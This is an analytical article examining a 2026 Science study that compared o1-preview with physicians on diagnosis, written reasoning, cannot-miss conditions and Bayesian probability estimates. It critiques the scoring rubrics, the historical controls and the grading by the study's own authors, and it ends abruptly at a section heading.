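Suppose two doctors write about a woman with chest pain. The first writes: "Two weeks after a knee operation, she has had acute breathlessness and sharp chest pain since this morning. A lung clot is most likely, given the operation and her low oxygen level. Pneumonia is less likely, as she has no fever or cough." This note gets all ten points. The second writes: "Chest pain and shortness of breath, cardiac or pulmonary. CT scan now." This note gets two points, one for the complaint and one for naming two categories of disease.

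The final diagnosis doesn't change either doctor's score. The second doctor still has a 2 even if the scan shows a clot and that doctor has found it quickly, and the first still has a 10 even if the woman turns out to have an inflamed heart.

A third or fourth supporting fact adds no points, so a long answer has less of an advantage here than on the treatment cases. But answers don't lose points for rambling. In Healio's *Q&A* (2024), Rodman said that GPT-4's answers tended to be "a bit unfocused, sometimes overly general". Their median score was still 10.

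### The perfect scores

| Who answered | Perfect answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

Brodeur and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for o1-preview compared with each of the other groups. That calculation treats the answers as independent, although each physician wrote several, and a physician who never explains the alternative diagnoses loses the same points every time.

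A stricter method counts each case once. With four answers per case, the attendings' 28 perfect answers could cover at most seven cases completely, so an attending gave at least one imperfect answer on at least 13 of the 20 cases. o1-preview did so on at most two. Even with the results arranged as unfavorably as possible for o1-preview, the p-value would be about 0.007, so luck is a poor explanation for its lead over the attendings.

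Counting only perfect scores makes the physicians look worse than they were. The median score was 9 for attendings and 8 for residents, so a typical attending's answer was one point short of a perfect 10, perhaps because it left out a single fact. In the earlier study, Cabral and colleagues counted any score from 8 to 10 as high. Healio reports that the estimated probability of a high score was 76% for attendings, 56% for residents and 99% for GPT-4.

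By that standard o1-preview could hardly have improved on GPT-4, and nearly all of GPT-4's 33 imperfect answers must have scored 8 or 9. The two models therefore differ by a point or two per answer, so the gap is sensitive to how strictly the graders read the rubric. Ling and Jain, who scored o1-preview's answers, gave the same score to 79 of the 80 (κ = 0.89). But as with the treatment cases, different people seem to have graded the earlier answers, since neither Ling nor Jain was an author of the 2024 study.

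Doctors also leave much of what they know out of their notes. Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, had clinicians rate residents' admission notes from late 2023. Only 35% of 155 notes from New York University and 48% of 92 from the University of Cincinnati had the explicitly ranked list required for both points on the differential diagnosis. The physicians in the Healer experiment had instructions to write out and justify their lists, which should have helped, but doctors who write short notes all day may not change their habits for one test.

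### Good explanations and wrong conclusions

When Schaye and colleagues developed the score, they did not have the patients' full records and did not judge whether the reasoning in a note was accurate. They expected a supervisor using the score on a ward to check accuracy as well.

Cabral and colleagues did count answers with incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives the rates as 13.8% for GPT-4, 12.5% for attendings and 2.8% for residents, which correspond to 11 of 80, 10 of 80 and 2 of 72 answers. The residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but also made the fewest errors, possibly because they wrote less and had fewer chances to be wrong. Rodman told Healio that GPT-4's errors were all minor and that pointing out some of them was nitpicking. Brodeur and colleagues do not report an error count for o1-preview, so its near-perfect score can't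 be compared with its error rate.

Newer models also combine good explanations with wrong conclusions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented blood cancer cases in which the model had to request each test result. For the 17 models that disclosed their full reasoning, 91% of the reasoning samples scored at least 6 on an adapted R-IDEA score, the level its designers consider high quality. Yet the 32 models averaged only 56% for accuracy across diagnosis, alternatives and treatment.

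The R-IDEA score was still informative in that experiment. Models that explained themselves better tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56, which means that the scores account for about a third of the variation in accuracy between models. (Another AI model assigned the R-IDEA scores, and the researchers checked a sample of 50.)

The score also can't show how a model reached its answer. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out that using tools like R-IDEA means assuming a written explanation is a meaningful account of the writer's reasoning. They consider this assumption doubtful for human doctors and much more doubtful for language models. They cite an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted steps one at a time from models' written reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Only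 about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, and the changes improved it about as often as they made it worse.

This suggests that a convincing justification is weak evidence of how the model works, though it doesn't prove that the other 90% had no effect, because a deleted step may have repeated something in the remaining text. The justification can still be useful to a doctor, who can check whether the patient had an operation and whether her oxygen is low, however the model arrived at its list.

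### A test that is too easy for newer models

Like the six diagnostic cases, this test has a ceiling effect that leaves newer models almost no room to score higher. A model with 80 perfect answers would beat o1-preview on only two of them, with a p-value of 0.5, so even a very large improvement in reasoning would not show up in the results.

Whether R-IDEA scores cluster near the maximum depends on the cases as well as the scoring system. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a pilot study with ten residents and ten cases, GPT-4's median score was 8 and the residents' was 7. In Braitsch and colleagues' blood cancer cases, the models' averages ranged from 6.5 to 9.6. Harder cases could make the score useful again for comparing models, though it would still measure only the quality of the explanation.

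### Dangerous conditions at triage

In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues explain that they used a second measure because accuracy alone ignores how much more harmful it is to miss some diagnoses than others. For each case, they took the list of cannot-miss diagnoses that three attending internists had verified in the 2024 study, and counted how many o1-preview named from the triage information alone. Two cases had no cannot-miss diagnoses, which left 18.

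Emergency doctors look first for conditions that could kill, so whether a list includes the diagnoses that must not be missed is closer to what they need to know at triage than the 67% accuracy from the emergency experiment. For a man with a sudden, severe headache, one doctor might list migraine, tension headache and a sinus infection, while another lists bleeding around the brain, meningitis and migraine. If he has a migraine, both lists count as accurate. But only the second would prompt someone to check for the bleeding, which could kill him within hours.

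In the median case, o1-preview listed 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, and the middle half of the results ran from 62% to 100%. In about five of the 18 cases, the model left out more than a third of these dangerous conditions. It had very little information to work from, and the physicians had the same difficulty. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between o1-preview and GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. They list this result among the study's limitations and call the cannot-miss diagnoses "crucial".

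This does not show that the four groups are equally safe. Each group had one answer per case, and the residents had covered only 16 of the 18 cases. As a rough sketch, suppose that the share of dangerous diagnoses on a list varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which roughly fits the spread of o1-preview's results. For two groups with 18 answers each, the standard error of the difference is then:

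25 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 8 points

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 17 points in each direction. If o1-preview really caught one more dangerous condition in every ten than attendings do, or one fewer, an experiment of this size would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. The researchers also corrected for multiple comparisons, which lowers that chance further. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 100 cases.

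Like the scoring of the test plans, this measure has no penalty for excess, so a model could score 100% by listing every deadly cause of headache for every patient with a headache. A fuller test would also count the dangerous conditions a model listed without good reason.

Other research gives some reason to measure safety separately from overall quality. Jiang and colleagues describe a test in which Ismail and colleagues gave leading models five deliberately difficult scenarios. The models met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42% of those essential for safety. Jiang and colleagues propose capping an answer's total score if it leaves out something essential, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for the omission.

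Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models on 29 written cases. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses early in a case, and Jiang and colleagues note that the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon. This is compatible with the emergency experiment, where o1's lead over the internists was clearest at triage, because early diagnosis is hard for people too. A model can be at its weakest there and still do better than a physician.

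The emergency patients could provide a larger sample with little extra work. A few physicians could read the 76 triage notes, write down the conditions that nobody should miss, and check them against the lists that o1 and the two internists have already written. With the same spread of results, the interval would extend about 8 points in each direction instead of 17. The limit of five diagnoses would lower everyone's scores, but it would also stop a participant from scoring well just by listing every deadly disease.

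## Estimating the probability of disease

Doctors need to judge which conditions a patient might have and how likely each one is. In the remaining experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test, and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 and 553 practitioners. o1-preview was usually closest to the reference values, and its answers varied much less than the practitioners'. But on one question it repeatedly gave nearly the same wrong answer, and the practitioners did better.

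### What a positive test means

The pretest probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test, given the patient's age, symptoms and risk factors and how common the disease is. The posttest probability is the chance once the result is in. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a positive result:

posttest probability = (pretest probability × sensitivity) / (pretest probability × sensitivity + (1 − pretest probability) × false positive rate)

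Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the disease who test positive.

Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of having a disease and takes a test that detects 90% of cases and is wrongly positive in 5% of people without the disease. If the result is positive, the chance of disease is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%.

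Of 1,000 such patients, 20 have the disease, and the test is positive for 18 of them. It is also positive for 49 of the 980 who don't have the disease. So only 18 of the 67 patients who test positive have the disease. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* credits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage with showing in 1995 that people reason better with counts like these than with percentages.

The chance that a positive test result is correct depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the test itself. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) illustrate this with a rapid test for COVID-19 in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. A positive result means a 2% chance of infection when five people in 10,000 are infected, but an 82% chance when one person in ten is. Many people instead assume that a test which detects 90% of cases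 must be right about 90% of the people it flags. Hefter et al. also gave 30 physicians eight problems of this kind, and 28 of them got the hardest one wrong.

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 18 in the example. Multiplying the initial odds of 2 to 98 by 18 gives 36 to 98, which is again a probability of about 27%. A result with a ratio close to 1 should hardly change the doctor's estimate.

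### The survey of 553 practitioners

The human answers come from a survey that Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) describe in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Daniel Morgan, the paper's first author, later co-wrote the *Science* study. The survey ran from June 2018 to November 2019, and 553 of the 723 people invited answered every question: 290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They filled in a paper form without looking anything up, and most took about 20 minutes.

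The survey's 492 physicians make up most of the "hundreds" in the *Science* abstract, since the comparison groups in the other five experiments total only about 200. Morgan's team recruited through group practices and residency programs in seven states and Washington, DC, and more than half of the respondents were still in training, so Brodeur and colleagues seem too generous in calling the sample nationally representative.

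Four of the five cases describe a patient in primary care. For each one, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. The researchers took the reference values from systematic reviews where they could, and otherwise from studies that guidelines often cite. A panel of physicians then agreed on a range for each answer.

The practitioners overestimated the probability of disease in every case. Morgan and colleagues reported that the estimates were 2 to 10 times what the scientific evidence supported, but some were larger. One patient was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer or particular risk factors. The median estimate of her chance of having it was 5%, about 20 times the reference range of 0.2 to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate was 50%, compared with a reference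 range of 3 to 9%.

The fifth case required only arithmetic. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects everyone who has it but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

Doctors can misjudge the probability of disease after a test by starting from the wrong probability or by giving the result the wrong weight. The pneumonia case, a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and weak breath sounds on one side, mostly shows the first mistake. Before the chest X-ray, the practitioners' median estimate was 80%, but the evidence supported 25 to 42%. After a positive X-ray, their median was 95%. The correct answer starting from 80% would have been about 91%, so they weighed the X-ray fairly well.

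The second mistake was much larger in the case of a 43-year-old woman with chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors. Practitioners estimated the probability that she had cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. After a positive exercise stress test, their median estimate rose from 10% to 70%, a 21-fold increase in the odds. According to the evidence, the result should multiply the odds by only 2.0 to 2.7 (the test's likelihood ratio), which would have raised the estimate to around 20%.

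Some doctors objected to the exercise itself. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine." Teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that doctors may be more consistent when asked for a decision instead of a number. A high estimate also doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment, since antibiotics are often reasonable when pneumonia is only moderately likely. But for the woman with chest pain, inflated estimates accompanied doubtful decisions. After her positive stress test, 78% of the practitioners said they would treat her for ischemia, although her chance of having it was at most 11%.

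### What the models answered

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a different number each time. The researchers therefore ran o1-preview 100 times on each case. GPT-4's answers, also 100 per case, come from *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), whose four authors all later worked on the *Science* paper.

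The table shows the median answer to each question, with the mean absolute error in parentheses, which is the average distance in percentage points between the answers and the reference value. The figures come from the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues. They imply that the team measured this distance from the middle of each reference range, so even an answer inside the range can count as slightly wrong.

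| Question | Reference | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the X-ray | 25–42% | 80% (47.7) | 72% (39.5) | 70% (31.6) |
| Positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% (38.5) | 95% (38.5) | 94.9% (37.5) |
| Negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% (39.9) | 25% (10.7) | 28.5% (14.8) |
| Breast cancer, before the mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% (8.5) | 1.4% (1.2) | 0.3% (0.2) |
| Positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% (47.6) | 7.8% (4.4) | 2.8% (3.5) |
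| Negative mammogram | under 0.05% | 5% (11.3) | 0.2% (0.2) | 0.1% (0.1) |
| Cardiac ischemia, before the stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% (11.9) | 2.5% (1.3) | 5% (2.4) |
| Positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% (56.3) | 68.7% (56.5) | 10.9% (5.7) |
| Negative stress test | 0.4–2.5% | 5% (8.6) | 5% (4.0) | 2% (1.0) |
| Urinary tract infection, before the culture | 0–1% | 20% (32.4) | 25.6% (26.2) | 15% (13.8) |
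| Positive culture | 0–8.3% | 80% (62.2) | 90% (87.8) | 90% (78.2) |
| Negative culture | 0–0.1% | 5% (11.8) | 5% (7.3) | 1% (1.8) |

The average error across the 12 questions was about 16 points for o1-preview, 23 for GPT-4 and 31 for the practitioners. o1-preview had a smaller error than GPT-4 on 10 questions and a smaller error than the practitioners on 11. But its median fell within the reference range on only three questions, compared with two for GPT-4 and none for the practitioners.

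More than half of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 comes from the positive stress test question. Without it, the average error is 17 points for o1-preview and 20 for GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues seem right to describe the two models as similar, with o1-preview "modestly outperforming" GPT-4 overall. o1-preview's lead over the practitioners is larger and doesn't depend on any one question, although the practitioners are again historical controls.

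### The stress test

The positive stress test was the only question on which o1-preview did far better than both GPT-4 and the practitioners. The correct answer may feel wrong to a doctor who has just seen an abnormal result. *Improved diagnostic accuracy through probability-based diagnosis* (2022), a brief by Morgan, Meyer and Korenstein for the US health agency AHRQ, explains Bayes' rule using a very similar patient, a 40-year-old woman with vague chest pain and no cardiac risk factors. Heart disease was so unlikely before her stress test that it remains unlikely after an abnormal result.

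GPT-4 started from a good median estimate, 2.5%, but then raised it to 69%. Going by these medians, it multiplied the odds by about 86. o1-preview's median estimate rose from 5% to 10.9%, which multiplied the odds by about 2.3, within the range the evidence supports.

GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. Rodman and colleagues found that it gave the correct answer of 2% almost every time in the fifth case, where the question supplied the test's accuracy. But for the stress test, it had to recall the accuracy and use it without a reminder. A reasoning model might do this in its chain of thought, by recalling the sensitivity and false positive rate and working out the answer.

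If o1-preview did that here, it did not do it reliably. Its median estimates imply that it multiplied the odds of disease by about 8 after a positive chest X-ray, when the evidence supports 2.6, and by about 51 after a positive urine culture, when the evidence supports 9. Its result for the stress test is impressive, but one good answer doesn't establish a general skill at weighing test results.

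o1-preview may also have seen the answers, since the survey and its reference values came out in 2021, well before the model's main training data ended. Memorization is unlikely to explain much of its performance, though. A model that remembered the published answers would hardly have put the chance of pneumonia at 70% before the X-ray, or the chance of a urinary infection at 90% after the culture.

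### A hundred similar answers can share one mistake

In the urinary case, a 65-year-old man comes in about his arthritis and mentions that his urine smells bad, but he has no pain or difficulty urinating. A positive culture would show bacteria in his urine, but without symptoms this is asymptomatic bacteriuria, which doctors now distinguish from an infection. The reference probability of an infection therefore stays below 9% even after a positive culture.

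Rodman and colleagues report that some practitioners recognized this but GPT-4 did not, probably because the question presented the case as a possible urinary tract infection. o1-preview seems to have made the same mistake. At least three-quarters of its estimates after a positive culture were 77% or higher. Most practitioners were also wrong, but at least a quarter of them answered 30% or lower, and the practitioners' average error was 16 points smaller than o1-preview's.

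Asking o1-preview another 100 times would not have corrected its mistake about what counts as an infection, because repetition only evens out random variation and the model made this mistake nearly every time. If a clinic relied on the model for 100 patients like this man, most of them might get antibiotics they didn't need. If each patient saw a different doctor instead, many would still get antibiotics, since 71% of the practitioners said they would prescribe them, but some patients would see a doctor who noticed the problem.

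A model can also look more accurate than its typical answer because its answers vary little. Before the urine culture, the practitioners' median estimate of 20% was closer to the truth than GPT-4's 26%, but GPT-4 had the smaller average error. Rodman's team thinks this is probably because GPT-4's estimates were less spread out. When the true probability is close to zero, large errors can only be overestimates, and a minority of practitioners who answered 80 or 90% would raise the group's average error a lot.

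A lower average error is still an advantage for patients, who usually see one doctor and don't get the median estimate of 553. After the same stress test, one practitioner might tell a patient with chest pain that the probability of disease is 50%, while another might say 90%. A consistent model would be valuable partly because the estimate would depend less on who was on duty.

But the spread of the practitioners' answers and the spread of o1-preview's measure different things. The practitioners differ in training, experience and the patients they usually see, and each might also give a somewhat different answer on another day. The 100 answers from o1-preview all come from one model, so they reflect only the kind of variation found within one person's answers. A single doctor asked the same question 100 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, might also be quite consistent.

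The spread of a model's answers also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words. The researchers used the default value of 1 for both models. A lower temperature would normally make a model's answers more alike without correcting a mistake they share.

The models can also make the same mistakes as doctors. After a positive chest X-ray, the median probability of pneumonia was 95% for the practitioners, 95% for GPT-4 and 94.9% for o1-preview, while the reference range was 46 to 65%. The reference could be too low for this patient, since the panel had to match her to the patients in published studies. It could also be too low if her X-ray was strikingly abnormal, because the survey described results only as positive or negative. But the models' agreement with the practitioners is weak evidence that the reference is too low, because the models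 learned about pneumonia partly from what doctors have written. If the reference is right, a doctor who was too sure of pneumonia and asked o1-preview for a second opinion would probably have become even more confident.

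## What the six experiments share and where they differ

In every experiment, o1 or o1-preview did better than the physicians on the main measure. The size of the lead and the quality of the comparison both varied a lot. The table shows leads over physicians without AI and, for written reasoning, over attending physicians only.

| Experiment | Model's lead | Significant? | Physicians tested in the same study? | Does a longer answer score higher? |
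|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 12 and 17 points at triage, 11 and 20 at the emergency physician's evaluation, 3 and 12 at admission | Yes at the first two touchpoints, no at admission | Yes | Hardly: five diagnoses at most |
| Published case conferences | About 37 points | Yes, by a rough calculation | No | Yes, up to ten diagnoses |
| Treatment and next steps | 48 points | Yes | No | Yes, up to a limit on each question |
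| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 20 points | No (p = 0.055) | No | Somewhat: three diagnoses, but more evidence for each |
| Written reasoning | 62.5 points in the share of perfect answers | Yes | No | A little: two facts per diagnosis are enough |
| Dangerous conditions at triage (same cases as written reasoning) | No clear lead | No | No | Yes: no penalty for excess |
| Probability of disease | Average error 15 points smaller | Not tested | No | No: each answer is a number |

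The figure for the case conferences is approximate because it compares o1-preview's results on 101 cases with those of clinicians who worked on 302 cases using search engines and references.

### Did the model win by writing more?

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Allen Li argues that the scoring explains much of this pattern. The model's lead is large on the treatment cases, where each extra item can earn points. Li considers it small or absent where the score depends on focused judgment, as with the dangerous conditions at triage, the unpublished diagnostic cases and the probability estimates. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), who ran the treatment test, raised a similar concern in their preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. They warned that the physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better "through verbosity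 alone".

The treatment cases fit Li's argument well, but the examples of focused judgment don't. The count of dangerous conditions rewards long lists as much as any measure in the study, so if long lists explained the model's success, o1-preview should have done especially well there. With only 18 cases, though, this is weak evidence either way. Length can't improve a probability estimate, yet o1-preview's average error was about half the practitioners'. Li writes that all groups overestimated the likelihood of uncommon conditions. They did on most questions, but o1-preview's median estimate for breast cancer before a mammogram was within the reference range.

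Long lists also can't explain the emergency result, because the researchers cut every list off after five diagnoses and o1 still led at triage. For 67.1% of patients, o1 listed the right diagnosis, or something very close, somewhere among its five entries. Li mistakenly says that o1 put the correct diagnosis first for these patients. If that were true, it would be strong evidence against Li's own explanation, because the rest of the list doesn't affect whether the first choice is right.

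On the case conferences, the prompt didn't limit how many diagnoses o1-preview could list, and Li points out that the model was right more often when ten suggestions counted than when only the first did. Its first suggestion alone was still right in 52% of its cases, while clinicians with search engines and references had the answer among their first ten in 44.4% of theirs.

The largest lead in the table is for written reasoning, where a third supporting fact adds no points. This result suggests a different version of Li's argument. Because the experiments use different scores, we can compare them by the share of the physicians' shortfall that the model avoided. That share was 96% for written reasoning, 88% for the unpublished diagnostic cases, 83% for the treatment cases, about 66% for the case conferences, about half for the probability estimates, and only 26 to 34% for emergency triage.

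The three highest figures come from tests in which participants had to write out evidence, reasons or plans, while the others come from tests that needed only names or numbers. A doctor who knows that the patient's preferences matter but doesn't type it loses points only on the tests with written explanations. So part of the model's lead may come from writing down everything relevant, which is useful to whoever reads the plan but doesn't show greater knowledge than the doctor's. The pattern is only suggestive, since the emergency experiment, which has the smallest share, was also the only one with unedited notes, blinded graders and newly tested physicians.

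A score that penalizes excess gives a more direct test of Li's argument. Wu and colleagues combine two measures in their project on harmful advice. Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of needed actions that the answer includes. The combined score, called F1, is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example of the invented man with weight loss and trembling hands, the doctor orders three of the ten reasonable tests, while a long answer includes nine of them and 16 needless ones. On a checklist without penalties, the long answer scores 90% and the doctor 30%. Scoring by F1, which combines precision and recall, reduces that lead from 60 points to five. The doctor has 100% precision and 30% recall, for an F1 of 46%, while the long answer has 36% precision and 90% recall, for an F1 of 51%.

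Wu and colleagues used a version of F1 that gives more weight to more harmful errors. They tested 101 generalist physicians on the same 100 cases as the models, and asked both for complete recommendations. Leading models working alone still scored higher than the physicians, including those with help from GPT-5.4. Newer models can therefore beat doctors on a test that penalizes inappropriate advice. However, the automated grader was strict about implied actions, which may again have lowered the scores of physicians who wrote briefly.

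### Physicians from earlier studies

Five of the six experiments used historical controls, which Li lists as a separate concern. In four of the five, the model had exactly the same cases as the earlier physicians. Li's statement in a summary that those physicians worked on different cases is therefore wrong for these four, and it is only partly true of the fifth, the conferences. The important differences are in who graded the answers and when, and in the conditions under which the physicians worked.

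In the treatment trial, three graders first practiced on answers from ten people and agreed on how to apply the rubric. Two of the three then scored each trial answer, and they met if their scores differed by more than 10%. Ling and Jain, who scored o1-preview's answers, used the same rubric but were not authors of that trial. Two pairs of careful graders can apply the same rubric differently, for instance in whether they count "check her labs" as a thyroid test.

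Motivation also matters. Goh and colleagues offered residents $100 and attendings $200 for completing an hour-long session, regardless of their scores. A doctor treating a real patient has more reason to be thorough. But newly recruited physicians would also have lacked that motivation, as the two internists who each had 228 lists to write presumably did. The passage of time probably matters less, because doctors' diagnostic skill is unlikely to have changed much in a few years.

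Another risk of historical controls is that researchers, who know the score to beat, could try several prompts and keep the one that works best. Brodeur and colleagues mostly reused or adapted the prompts from the earlier studies, which reduces this risk.

GPT-4's results help show how much of o1-preview's lead depends on the historical comparison. In both earlier trials, blinded graders scored GPT-4's answers together with the physicians'. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 led the physicians by 16 points on the unpublished diagnostic cases, so an older model had already achieved most of o1-preview's 20-point lead in a fair comparison.

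For the treatment cases, by contrast, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reported that GPT-4 led physicians with conventional resources by only 7.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 15.4). About 41 points of o1-preview's 48-point lead over those physicians are therefore its lead over GPT-4, which depends entirely on comparing scores from different graders. Historical controls could distort the 48-point lead, the most quoted number in the study, more than any other result.

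Neither differences between graders nor the use of historical controls can explain all the results. In the probability experiment, which had no graders, o1-preview still did much better than the practitioners, and o1 led at triage in the emergency experiment, which had no historical controls.

### Scoring by the study's own authors

The four internists who scored the model's answers are all co-authors. Peter Brodeur, one of the two first authors, settled disagreements in the experiments on treatment, the unpublished diagnostic cases and written reasoning. The emergency experiment was the only one in which the graders did not know whose answers they were scoring.

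Aldo Faisal told the Science Media Centre that the evaluation was "exemplary", and mentioned its blinded emergency comparison and validated rubrics. His praise for the rubrics is too broad, because *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* acknowledges that nobody had gathered evidence, outside the trial it reports, that the treatment rubric measures what it should.

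The graders' declared financial interests give them no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Rodman is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. Kanjee receives royalties from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, one of the references the physicians could use. Horvitz's employer, Microsoft, is a major investor in OpenAI, but Horvitz did not score any answers.

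Enthusiasm is a more likely source of bias. People who have worked on a question for years may hope for a striking result and score borderline answers generously. How much this could affect the results depends on how much the scoring leaves to judgment. On the treatment case about atrial fibrillation, the 48-percentage-point lead equals about 11 of the 23 available points. A grader could hardly award that many unearned points by accident when the rubric lists each one.

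The result on written reasoning depends more on how strictly the answers were graded. The typical attending scored one point short of perfect, so slightly more generous grading could account for a good part of the 62.5-point gap. Outsiders could check this, because the team has published its rubrics and analysis code, and researchers can request the cases for every experiment except the one on emergency patients.

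### Text only

In all six experiments, the model and the physicians worked from typed text. The model never had to interpret a scan or a sound. Even in the emergency records, a radiologist had already described each scan in words, and a doctor had decided which chest sounds to write down.

Giving the model and the physicians the same text is a fair test of reading, but it removes information that only the physicians would normally have. Rodman told Narang that a doctor at the bedside can "hear the hesitation" in patients' voices. The physicians' scores therefore probably underestimate how well they diagnose their own patients. The model's scores are closer to what it could do in a hospital, as long as someone else examines the patient and writes good notes.

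Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that AI models reason less well about images and other non-text material. They hope that AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, will let researchers test models on what people say and how they say it. High scores on such tests will need careful checking. Wu and colleagues point to research in which models did well on medical imaging questions without receiving the images, apparently because the accompanying text contained enough clues. Some models also confidently described images they had not received.

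### A study in which the models failed more than 80% of the time

On 13 April 2026, less than three weeks before the *Science* paper came out, another Boston team published a seemingly opposite result. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 29 written cases. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model's list of possible diagnoses was inadequate in more than 80% of attempts. But the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information.

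The choice of models explains little of the contrast, since o1 was among the 21 that Rao and colleagues tested. They left optional reasoning settings off, while the *Science* team, according to Li, set its models' reasoning effort to high. Leaving those settings off may have held back some of the 21 models, but o1 always reasons before it answers. As a group, the models designed for reasoning did better than the others, which agrees with the *Science* study.

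The cases come from the MSD Manual, a medical reference with free teaching cases online. The models may have seen the answers in training, which would have raised their scores, so the choice of cases doesn't easily explain the results either. Each model worked through every case three times and received the information in stages. A medical student compared each answer with the manual's key.

The scoring rules differ much more. The manual's questions ask the reader to select every option that applies, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included all the correct options and no wrong ones. In the emergency experiment, an answer needed only one correct entry among five.

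Suppose the answer key for the woman with sudden breathlessness contains a lung clot, pneumonia, a heart attack and heart failure. A list with only the first three fails under Rao's rule because it omits heart failure. A list with all four plus a collapsed lung also fails if the key counts a collapsed lung as wrong. Both lists get a Bond score of 5 because they include the clot.

Rao's rule produces high failure rates even for a fairly good model. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all eight right is:

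0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

The model would fail on 83% of the questions while being right about four options in five.

The study's own results suggest that something like this happened. Rao and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a pentagon and use its area, as a share of the largest possible pentagon, as an overall score called PrIME-LLM. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the pentagon, the score is:

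(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 45% on differential diagnosis, even with perfect answers to everything else. With an accuracy of only 20%, it could not have scored above 0.68. The accuracy figures must therefore include partial credit for many lists that are treated as worthless in the failure rate. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and in the paper's regression, accuracy on differential diagnosis was 8 points lower than on the choice of tests and 21 points lower than on the final diagnosis. These figures imply that the average accuracy on differential diagnosis was in the 70s.

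Most of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from different standards for a correct list. The remaining 21-point gap is a real weakness, though much smaller than the contrast between "more than 90%" right and "more than 80%" wrong suggests. Some of the gap may come from the questions, because selecting several correct options is harder than selecting one.

Unlike the Bond score, Rao's rule accounts for the harm that wrong entries can do. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, explains that the list determines which tests a doctor orders. A patient with a stroke might lose an hour while doctors rule out conditions that never belonged on the list. But the failure rate treats one harmless extra entry the same as a missed stroke. It also can't distinguish lists that are too short from lists that are too long, so it doesn't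 support the paper's claim that models settle on single answers too early.

Succi also told Medical Economics that models still can't reason with limited information "the way a doctor can". The study provides no evidence for this because it tested no doctors, and Rao and colleagues state that they did not design it to compare models with people. Doctors might fail most of the same questions under the same rule. In the emergency experiment, two internists worked from the same few lines as o1, and o1 did better.

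Succi finds it striking that differential diagnosis has hardly improved since the team tested an early version of ChatGPT in 2023, but all-or-nothing scoring can hide a lot of improvement. With eight options, a model that went from judging 70% of them correctly to 80% would make a third fewer mistakes, while its failure rate would only fall from 94% to 83%.

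## How the claim changed from preprint to journal to headlines

Brodeur and colleagues released their results in a preprint in December 2024, an expanded preprint in June 2025, and *Science* in April 2026. The numbers hardly changed between the last two versions, but the conclusion became more modest. Some news stories then went further than any version by saying that AI had beaten emergency doctors.

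### Two preprints

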